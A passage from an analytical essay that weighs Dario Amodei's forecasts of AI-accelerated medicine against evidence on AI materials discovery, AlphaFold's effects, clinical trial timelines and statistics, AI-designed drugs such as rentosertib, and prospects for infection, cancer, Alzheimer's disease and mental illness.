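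In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Those successes show that many of the predictions are accurate, but the more important criticism was that there was little evidence the crystals were useful.

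In 2023 the team at an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The laboratory's software had misidentified some of what the robots made.

In May 2025 MIT asked for the withdrawal of a paper that for a few months had seemed to provide much better evidence from industry. MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), was a preprint by an MIT doctoral student. It described a large company that had given an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists. The scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and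 the company's product prototypes supposedly increased by 17%. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor had both praised the work.

The disavowed paper had appeared to trace AI's effect from ideas to products by fairly comparing scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it. No study of AlphaFold comes close to that, so anyone who became more optimistic because of the paper should return to their earlier view. They shouldn't become more pessimistic than that, because the disavowal isn't evidence that AI fails to help inventors.

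### Whether more papers mean more progress

*Could AI Slow Science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that science has a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew roughly 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor think progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. If something other than the number of papers limits science, AI that helps people write more of them will not help much. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

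They also worry that AI could make the real problem worse, because scientists may accept accurate predictions without understanding why they work. Astronomers who believed the Earth was at the centre of the universe made good predictions by adding more and more small circles to the planets' orbits. A powerful enough prediction machine might have let them keep that model indefinitely.

Errors can also spread faster than corrections. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a paper that used AI to predict the functions of 450 unknown enzymes. The paper appeared in a respected journal and drew 22,000 views. Other scientists then found hundreds of incorrect predictions, but their correction received a fraction of the attention.

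AI may also narrow what scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But as scientists adopted AI, the range of topics they collectively studied shrank by 4.63%, probably because they moved towards subjects with plenty of data. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, since ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt it, and AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers.

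Evidence on the effects of AlphaFold itself is mixed. Mohnen and Gans found that it led laboratories to do more follow-up work on proteins they had already studied, often to see how a protein moves or binds to other molecules. The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not increase, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common. They point out that future AI will be trained on the results of today's experiments, so it could learn from a narrower sample of nature.

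Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share of laboratory work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures it predicts with confidence. Sun and colleagues think AI broadens research when it gives the most new information about unfamiliar subjects, and narrows it when it mainly helps with familiar ones.

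The two teams define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the teams also disagree about what happened to the well-predicted proteins. Hill and Stein's data support the more optimistic view for basic research outside structural biology, where attention moved towards less-studied proteins.

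Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against treating a rising number of papers as proof of progress. It is much weaker against a computer-checked proof of an old conjecture, because mathematicians wanted that result regardless of how many papers describe it. Amodei could also reply that his virtual biologist would work on the bottleneck itself, by running experiments and improving methods, instead of adding to the volume of research. The automated laboratories are an early attempt at this, but they are still slow and closely supervised.

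### Which stages became faster

The speed-ups below come from very different measurements, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Field | Stage that became faster | Measured change | Stage that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Getting a first model of a shape | From months or years to a free download | Experimental structures, at an almost unchanged rate |
| Basic protein research | Work on previously unsolved proteins | 15–40% more papers, relative to solved proteins | Early drug tests on those proteins, with no significant increase |
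| Gene-editing tools | Searching DNA data for candidates | One search in 21.5 hours, with no human time for comparison | Finding out what the new enzyme does |
| Biomedical data analysis | Running an analysis | From months to minutes, by Roberts and colleagues' account | Collecting the data and testing the conclusions in patients |
| Automated biology | Moving from one experiment to the next | No reliable overall figure | Checking plans and repairing equipment |
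| Materials | Proposing stable crystals | About 380,000 candidates in one project | Making them and finding a use |
| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | A 35-year-old problem solved, and the proof checked a day later | People's understanding of the results |

Only mathematics has clearly reached the pace that Amodei forecast for biology. In biology, the largest gains are in prediction and analysis, and the gains get smaller at each step from there to treating patients. AlphaFold made it possible to get a first structure for a protein at almost no cost. Basic research on the affected proteins grew by tens of percent, but early drug testing has not measurably changed.

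## Why clinical trials may keep cures slow

AI has so far done little to shorten clinical trials, the tests that a drug must pass in people. A new drug normally goes through three phases of these trials after laboratory and animal experiments.

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Typical length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dozens of people, often healthy | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Up to two years | About 50% |
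| 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Two to three years | 29–40% |
| 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients | Does it really work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Two to four years | About 58% |

The economics publication ProMarket puts the Phase 2 success rate at about 40%, while the data firm PitchBook puts it at 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Multiplying the rates for all three phases gives a drug an 8–12% chance of passing every one. Ruxandra Teslo gives a similar figure, about 10%, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 reply to Amodei. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the whole process typically takes 7–8 years.

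At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of a five-year compressed century would still be in trials at the end. Over ten years, only drugs that AI found in the first two or three years could finish trials, and scientists would have no time to learn from a failure and try again.

### Amodei's case for one-year trials

Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the harm. He agreed that bureaucracy adds delay, but said regulators have faster routes for drugs with large effects. The mRNA vaccines for Covid took nine months, and he thought two would have been enough. He expected a very good drug to need about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for "a few tries" within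 5 to 10 years.

The arithmetic of trial size supports him. Statisticians measure a drug's effect by dividing the average difference between treated and untreated patients by the standard deviation, which is how widely patients vary. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, a drug that lowers it by 3 points has a standardised effect, d, of 0.2. A drug that lowers it by 12 points has an effect of 0.8. For a trial with two equal groups,

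patients per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

Using 1.96 in the sample-size formula limits the risk of a false alarm from a useless drug to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The weaker drug needs about 400 patients per group. The stronger one, whose effect is four times as large, needs about 25, or a sixteenth as many.

The Covid vaccines are a more complicated example than Amodei suggests. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Even with an effect that large, the trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, because most people don't catch a given disease within a few months, even in a pandemic. Of roughly 22,000 people who received a placebo, 162 fell ill, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. The trial was fast because the virus was spreading quickly and the companies could recruit tens of thousands of volunteers within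 months.

Researchers could also have run a challenge trial, in which they deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison* explains that researchers ran none before regulators approved the vaccines in December 2020, partly for ethical reasons. England began its Covid challenge studies in May 2021.

### What a strong effect does not shorten

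Even a small trial takes time to recruit patients, especially for a rare disease. It must also last long enough for the drug to act. If doctors want to know whether patients are better after a year, the trial takes at least a year.

Small trials also miss rare side effects. Suppose a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 25 people has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such case. To have a 95% chance, researchers would have to give the drug to about 3,000 people. Patients with a deadly cancer might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person taking a drug to prevent a disease might not.

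Some harms also appear late. Widely used osteoporosis drugs called bisphosphonates can cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone, mainly in people who have taken them for years. A one-year trial would probably have missed these fractures even with many thousands of participants.

### Teslo's reply

Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, was responding to Amodei's February 2026 interview with Patel. She quotes Amodei as speculating that better drug design would cut trials to a year. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, and Amodei says only that they will be much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The misattribution hardly affects her argument, because Amodei had given the one-year figure in his 2024 essay.

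She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI might design drugs that are much more likely to work, but hospitals would still have to recruit patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials and satisfy regulators. She compares this to London's housing shortage, where architects can use AI to draw better floor plans but planning rules would still stop people from building the houses.

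If the success rate rose from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. But each drug would take as long to arrive as it does now, so patients would wait years for any benefit and then get a great deal at once.

Teslo thinks AI's drugs are unlikely to become so dependable that trials are a formality any time soon. Large Phase 3 trials mainly confirm that a drug works and is safe, but scientists use small early trials mainly to learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which imperfectly predict what happens in people. To predict a drug's effects with near certainty, these systems would need far more data from early human trials. They can therefore improve only as fast as those trials produce results, which is another case of serial dependence.

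Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and drug tests on these rats are a good predictor of how women will respond. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development because the trials are so expensive. Fractures are infrequent and hard to predict, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

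This is strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't guarantee a fast trial, but weaker evidence against Amodei's 2024 argument, which was about the size of a drug's effect. Suppose 2% of patients on standard treatment would break a hip within three years, and a new drug would cut this to 1.4%. A trial would need about 7,300 patients per group, or 14,600 in all, which is within Teslo's range. If the drug prevented every hip fracture, the trial would need fewer than 400 per group.

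A company could also use the larger effect to run a shorter trial instead of a smaller one. With 7,300 people in each group, about eight of those on standard treatment would break a hip in the first two months. If nobody on the new drug did, that would be convincing evidence that it worked. The Covid vaccine trials were fast for the same reason. But a drug that strengthens bone would probably take longer than two months to work, and the company would still have to pay for a trial with more than 14,000 people.

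A reader made a similar objection at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay. If a miracle drug for a chronic disease made every patient healthy within a few months, the reader argued, nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. That is probably right for diseases with obvious symptoms. The argument doesn't work for preventive drugs, because a healthy person who takes one and stays healthy might have stayed healthy anyway. Anti-ageing drugs are the extreme case, since researchers might have to follow people for decades.

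Teslo also expects slow trials to affect which drugs companies develop. She cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. Regulators accepted early markers of success in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The researchers estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment in it by 7–23%, partly because the company would have more years to sell it before the patent expired. So even if AI produced good drug candidates for every disease, companies might mostly test the ones that needed only short trials.

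### Surrogate endpoints and faster early trials

Researchers can shorten a long trial by measuring something that changes sooner. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients in itself, such as survival or a fracture. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign that predicts a clinical endpoint, as bone density predicts fractures. Once researchers have validated a surrogate, every company working on that disease can use it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the validation.

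Teslo has studied a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She thinks it was slowed mainly by trial data scattered among companies, weak funding, and an opaque and needlessly long regulatory process, rather than by the science. AI can help find promising markers and analyse data from many trials together, but it can't make companies share their data.

Regulators have good reasons to be careful, though. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride increased the density of women's spines by 35% over four years. But the women had about as many new spinal fractures as those on placebo, and broke other bones more often. A trial that measured only bone density would have made fluoride look effective. An AI that designed drugs to improve a surrogate like bone density could easily produce more cases like this, unless someone also checked the clinical endpoint, in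 this case fractures.

Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the researchers then notify the national regulator instead of waiting for its permission. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually review a Phase 1 trial before it starts. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, though this evidence is informal. The reform would mostly speed up early trials, which help researchers learn about a drug, rather than the long later trials that validate it.

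AI might also make trials more efficient. In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan argues that researchers rarely lack ideas for drugs and that testing them is the expensive part. Mahajan works at Noetik, a start-up that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and Mahajan would count cutting that to 70% as success. This would mean six times as many successful drugs from the same number of attempts.

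Another company, Unlearn.AI, uses records from past Alzheimer's trials to simulate how patients would have fared without a new drug. If regulators accepted this simulation in place of a real comparison group, a trial could recruit about half as many people. But the simulation would need a lot of human data, which companies rarely share and sometimes throw away. Mahajan admits it is "not obviously true" that any of this work has produced benefits yet.

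### How AI-designed drugs have fared

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The same consultancy's *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites the most careful recent count, from an analysis presented at a cancer conference. The analysis found that 117 drugs developed with the help of AI had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. Other trackers count more than 170 programmes because they use looser definitions, and no regulator records whether a company used AI.

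The usual success rates cited for AI-discovered drugs come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen drugs, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). It found that 80–90% passed Phase 1, far above the historical average, but only about 40% passed Phase 2. The analysis suggests that AI is good at designing molecules with the properties a drug needs, such as being safe enough to take. Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients, which depends on whether scientists have understood the disease.

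If 85% of AI-designed drugs passed Phase 1, and they then passed Phase 2 and Phase 3 at the same rates as other drugs (40% and 58%), about 20% would get through all three phases, compared with about 12% of ordinary drugs by the same calculation. That would be an improvement, but the drugs would still fail most often in Phase 2, where Amodei's forecast most depends on their success.

PitchBook is more optimistic because it compares AI-designed drugs' 40% success rate in Phase 2 with its lower industry average of 29%. But BioSpace notes that the 40% comes from just 10 completed trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so nobody can yet tell whether these drugs do better than average.

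Individual AI-designed drugs have had mixed results. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first to enter human trials. Its early research took less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers abandoned it two years after human testing began. BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe but failed to relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company set up to build on AlphaFold, had raised $2.1 billion in a single funding round but had not dosed a patient by mid-2026.

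A few drugs designed with AI have reached Phase 3. In December 2025 Generate:Biomedicines began Phase 3 testing of its AI-engineered antibody for severe asthma. The two trials will enrol about 1,600 patients.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a stricter test of what AI can do, because AI both identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. The protein, TNIK, helps drive the scarring. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to having a drug candidate. It then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

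Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the Phase 2 results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. As *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes, 71 patients in China received one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 mL among those on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. This was encouraging, because patients with the disease normally lose lung capacity. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

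With about 18 patients per group, the trial could reliably detect only a standardised effect of about 0.9 or more. A difference this large between such small groups could easily be partly due to chance. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, another drug for the disease, bexotegrast, also slowed the loss of lung capacity over 12 weeks. Its developer then ended a larger trial in 2025 after safety monitors recommended stopping treatment.

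Insilico decided to skip the larger Phase 2 trial that would normally come next in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July. In a separate announcement in September, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company reported that the first patient had received a dose on September 9, and that the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's schedule:

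| Stage | Planned end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 months |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulatory review | September 2030 | 6 months |

Recruitment takes more than half of these four years, so Amodei is right that a stronger drug would save time. If rentosertib worked so well that the trial needed only 50 patients, Insilico could recruit them in about four months at the same rate. The last phase alone would then take 26 months instead of 48, still more than twice Amodei's one-year figure for an entire drug.

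Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that AI helps a company get to a drug candidate quickly, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come almost 11 years later. If the company's 18 months of early research replaced the usual four and a half years, AI would have saved three years out of almost 14, making the whole process about 1.3 times as fast.

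### What regulators have begun to change

By 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on regulation. He told Patel that he worried about the approval process getting "jammed up" with new drugs, and he wrote in his policy essay that AI will overload it without reform. He wants the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency, to set standards now for accepting AI in place of some tests. For example, AI could predict whether a drug is toxic, choose doses or simulate a comparison group. Like Teslo, he also wants more surrogate endpoints. The two now disagree mainly about how much trials would speed up if drugs got better without such reforms.

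Regulators have taken some steps in this direction. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model is reliable enough to support claims about a drug's safety or effectiveness. In March the European Medicines Agency approved an AI tool for use in trials, where it helps doctors judge liver samples, and the FDA accepted the same tool in December. In January 2026 the two agencies published joint principles for using AI in drug development.

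In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs. It hoped to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, using computer models and lab-grown human cells instead. This could bring some drugs into human trials sooner and avoid misleading results from animals. But if the new tests miss a drug's dangers, it could harm the first people who take it.

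Two months later the FDA introduced vouchers for selected companies, promising them a decision within one or two months of applying instead of the usual 10 to 12. Most of these changes affect the time before human trials begin or after they end. On a schedule like rentosertib's, even an instant decision would save only six of the 48 months, because recruiting and treating the patients takes more than three years.

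## Forecasts for infection, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness

Slow trials matter more for some diseases than for others. Doctors can see within days whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, but researchers may have to follow healthy people for years to find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease. The evidence for Amodei's predictions also varies by disease. His predictions for infections and cancer extend a decades-long decline in deaths, while his predictions for mental illness rest only on a hopeful argument about neuroscience.

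Many specialists rejected Amodei's November claim that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in less than a decade. Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness; his reply did not mention heart disease. Marcus (2026) collected similar reactions in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is "very optimistic" about AI in health care, also said it was impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" because most of biology is still unmapped and randomized trials take so long.

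These critics were answering a version of the forecast that left out the essay's conditions, so they haven't refuted the claim that powerful AI could do all this within ten years of its arrival. Their objections to Amodei's deadline are stronger. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, notes that most of Anthropic's own drug research has not reached human testing. If trials take as long as usual, a cure by then would have to come from almost the first drugs anyone tried.

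### Infectious disease

Amodei expects medicine to prevent or reliably treat nearly all natural infectious diseases. He reasons that most of the progress came in the 20th century and that we could "finish the job" in a compressed 21st. Infections caused about a third of American deaths in 1900, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). Over the next 80 years, the death rate from infections fell by 95%, from 797 per 100,000 people to 36. Clean water and better living conditions caused much of that fall before antibiotics existed. The rate then rose to 63 by 1995, largely because of HIV, so a new germ can reverse the trend.

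Amodei thinks mRNA points towards "vaccines for anything". An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a germ, which the immune system then learns to attack. Designers can make a new vaccine mostly by changing the instructions, but they need to know which piece will provoke lasting protection. For some germs, nobody knows. Moderna tested an mRNA vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm unborn babies, in more than 7,000 people. In October 2025 the company reported that the vaccine had prevented only 6–23% of infections, depending on how researchers counted them. Scientists have also spent four decades looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one. AI might find better targets, which mRNA technology doesn't do by itself.

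There is better evidence that AI can design antibiotics. In August 2025, researchers at MIT reported two new ones, for drug-resistant gonorrhoea and for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. MIT's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* says the team made 22 of the molecules AI had designed to kill the species MRSA belongs to, and six worked well in a laboratory dish. The best one cleared MRSA skin infections in mice. Six out of 22 is impressive for entirely new molecules, though the 22 included only molecules that chemists could make. According to a review, *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, the drawbacks of this approach include molecules that are hard to make, bind weakly or violate the rules of chemistry.

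The two antibiotics needed another one to two years of refinement before human trials, according to *AI designs antibiotics for gonorrhoea and MRSA superbugs* in The Annapurna Express. If trials then take seven or eight years, the drugs would reach patients between 2033 and 2035. They might arrive sooner, because antibiotic trials don't need to follow patients for long.

Amodei makes an exception for bacteria that keep evolving resistance in hospitals, which he thinks could stop medicine from preventing or treating all infectious disease. Researchers estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021 and forecast that they will cause 1.91 million in 2050.

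Phages, viruses that infect bacteria, may be one answer, because scientists could redesign them as the bacteria change. In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics (2026) announced that a patient had received phages designed with its AI model, Omnii-1. According to Bender's *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (2026), the patient's *E. coli* infection had resisted both antibiotics and existing phages. The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. But EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) reports that the company hasn't said whether the patient got better.

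Money may be a bigger obstacle to new antibiotics than chemistry. Doctors try to save new antibiotics for infections that nothing else can treat, so the companies that make them sell very little. Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. AI could make new antibiotics cheaper to discover, but someone would still have to pay to test and manufacture drugs that doctors try not to use.

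Politics can also slow medical progress. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Amodei had argued that effective medical treatments have an unusually good record of reaching people. That is true of most drugs, but the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years, even though it has had a very effective vaccine since the 1960s.

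### Cancer

Amodei thinks cancer is probably the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely, and that some rare, difficult cancers may persist. He still considers reductions of 95% or more possible, in new cases as well as deaths. His argument is that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, so human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. The calculation is

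share of today's death rate left after n years = (1 − yearly fall)ⁿ.

A decline of 2% a year would leave about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after a century. That 87% fall would count as eliminating most cancer, but a 95% fall would take about 148 years.

The actual decline has been slower than 2% a year. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* reports that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3% a year. From 2014 to 2023 it fell by 1.5% a year.

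| Yearly fall in the death rate | Fall after 50 years | Fall after 100 years | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 64% | 87% | 148 years |
| 1.5% (2014–2023) | 53% | 78% | 198 years |
| 1.3% (1991–2023) | 48% | 73% | About 230 years |

A tenfold speed-up of the existing trend would not produce a 95% reduction within ten years at any of these rates. Even an 87% reduction in a decade would require the death rate to fall by about 18% a year.

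*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline in cancer mortality largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Treatment and diagnosis have clearly improved, since 70% of American patients now survive at least five years (after allowing for other causes of death), compared with 49% in the mid-1970s. But researchers at the US National Cancer Institute and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of the deaths averted from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020, mostly because people smoked less. AI can't repeat that gain ten times as fast, because each smoker can quit only once and the full benefit takes decades to appear. New treatments would have to become the main cause of the decline and make it much faster than it has been.

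Amodei has no downward trend in new cancer cases to extend. The American Cancer Society says many cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, are still becoming more common. Breast cancer in women rose by 1% a year from 2013 to 2022. At that rate, it would become 2.7 times as common in a century, though this mainly shows how unreliable such extrapolations are. The Society estimates that Americans could avoid at least 40% of new cancers by changing known risks such as smoking, excess weight and alcohol. To reach the 95% reduction he forecasts, Amodei is relying on drugs that would destroy tumours as soon as they begin to form. He is particularly excited about these drugs, but researchers would have to test them on healthy people, which takes a long time.

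An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, explains why AlphaFold's success will be hard to repeat with cancer. Cancer research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, which AlphaFold learned from. Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and the treatment might be a pill for one and a living cell for another, whereas AlphaFold always had to predict a protein's shape.

Much of the missing information is also hard to collect. A doctor can sample a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug, but measuring a cell's contents kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells evolve. Experiments on cells in a dish leave out the rest of the body, so they miss the signals tumours send to prepare other organs for the cancer's arrival. The most important result, whether patients live longer, also takes the most time to measure.

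Amodei has a good answer to part of this. A million copies of an AI could work on 200 diseases at once, so the variety of cancers would be less of a problem for them than for human researchers. They could also run experiments to collect the missing data. Doctors don't always need to understand a cancer fully to treat it. CAR-T therapy has cured some people with leukaemia, and drugs that block the signals restraining the immune system work against many kinds of tumour.

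Personalized treatment, another of Amodei's predictions, has already begun. Moderna and Merck tailor a vaccine to the mutations in each patient's tumour. In a trial of 157 people with melanoma, adding the vaccine to an existing drug reduced the risk of recurrence or death by about half over roughly three years. Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to say that AI discovered this vaccine, although machine learning played a part in its development.

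The answer works less well for measurements that take years or for finding enough patients. Separate treatments for 200 cancers would each need trials, and some of those cancers are rare.

Several people who work in the field expect something between Amodei's forecast and slow, ordinary progress. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, similarly told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do. Nicolas Kirchuk, who heads a cancer-drug company and is quoted by Marcus, thinks it is realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV. That would be an enormous achievement, but it would not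 reduce the number of new cases.

### Alzheimer's disease

Amodei is "bullish" about Alzheimer's because he thinks scientists have mostly lacked the right tools. They know that a protein called beta-amyloid builds up in patients' brains, but not exactly how it relates to the disease. He expects better measurement to isolate the cause, and thinks there is a good chance that a fairly simple treatment could then prevent the disease. He is less hopeful for people who are already ill, because the damage may be very hard to reverse.

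Scientists' task is much easier when a disease has one cause. They traced sickle cell anaemia to a single faulty molecule, and since 2023 doctors have been able to treat it with CRISPR. Transformer points out that nobody has found a single cause like this for Alzheimer's.

Amyloid was the leading candidate for the cause of Alzheimer's, and drug companies have now tested the idea thoroughly. Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. If the placebo group declined at a steady rate, it reached 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed the decline by roughly five months. About one in eight patients on lecanemab had swelling in the brain, usually without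 symptoms. A similar drug, donanemab, has also slowed the disease modestly.

These results may mean that amyloid is only one of several causes, or that the drugs come too late, since amyloid starts building up 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear. Amodei's hope of simple prevention is much more plausible if the problem is timing, and a small study of people with a rare inherited form of the disease supports that explanation. Among the 22 people who had no symptoms at the start and took an amyloid-clearing drug for the longest time, about eight years on average, the risk of developing symptoms appeared to fall by half. This is promising, but far too few people took part to be sure.

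Larger prevention trials take years. One gave an older antibody to healthy people with raised amyloid for about four and a half years and found no benefit, though that drug didn't clear the amyloid already in the brain. A trial of lecanemab in about 1,400 people without symptoms finished recruiting in late 2024 and treats each participant for four years, so it can't finish before late 2028. If it failed, testing another idea would probably take most of Amodei's decade.

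Measurement has already improved a great deal. Doctors can see amyloid on a brain scan, and in May 2025 American regulators cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's. These tools make it easier to choose patients and check whether a drug is reaching its target, but they have not revealed a simple cause, and better readings may not mean that patients are doing better. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had improved biological markers of the disease without slowing its progress in two trials of 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's.

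The best evidence for a simple preventive treatment comes from a shingles vaccination program in Wales. In 2013 Wales offered the vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, but not to anyone born earlier. Researchers compared people born just before and just after that date, who should otherwise have been alike. They estimated that getting the vaccine reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The study covered all dementia, not only Alzheimer's, and the reason for the effect is unclear. The researchers needed only a clever idea and old medical records, and an AI could search many more such records without waiting for a new experiment.

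### Mental illness

Amodei expects AI to speed up four lines of work in neuroscience, which together could cure or prevent most mental illness:

- **Molecular biology, chemistry and genetics.** AI would help to invent drugs that change how brain cells signal to one another, and to find the genes involved in mental illness.
- **Measuring and changing the activity of neurons.** Optogenetics can already do both in animals. Scientists have also proposed "molecular ticker tapes", which would record the firing of huge numbers of individual neurons.
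- **Computational neuroscience.** Researchers can study an artificial neural network without cutting into a brain, and some of what they learn may apply to both. Amodei mentions a mechanism that AI researchers found in artificial networks and that others later found in mice.
- **Help with behaviour.** AI could develop new kinds of therapy, help patients stick to existing ones, and act as a coach that studies how a person deals with others and suggests improvements.

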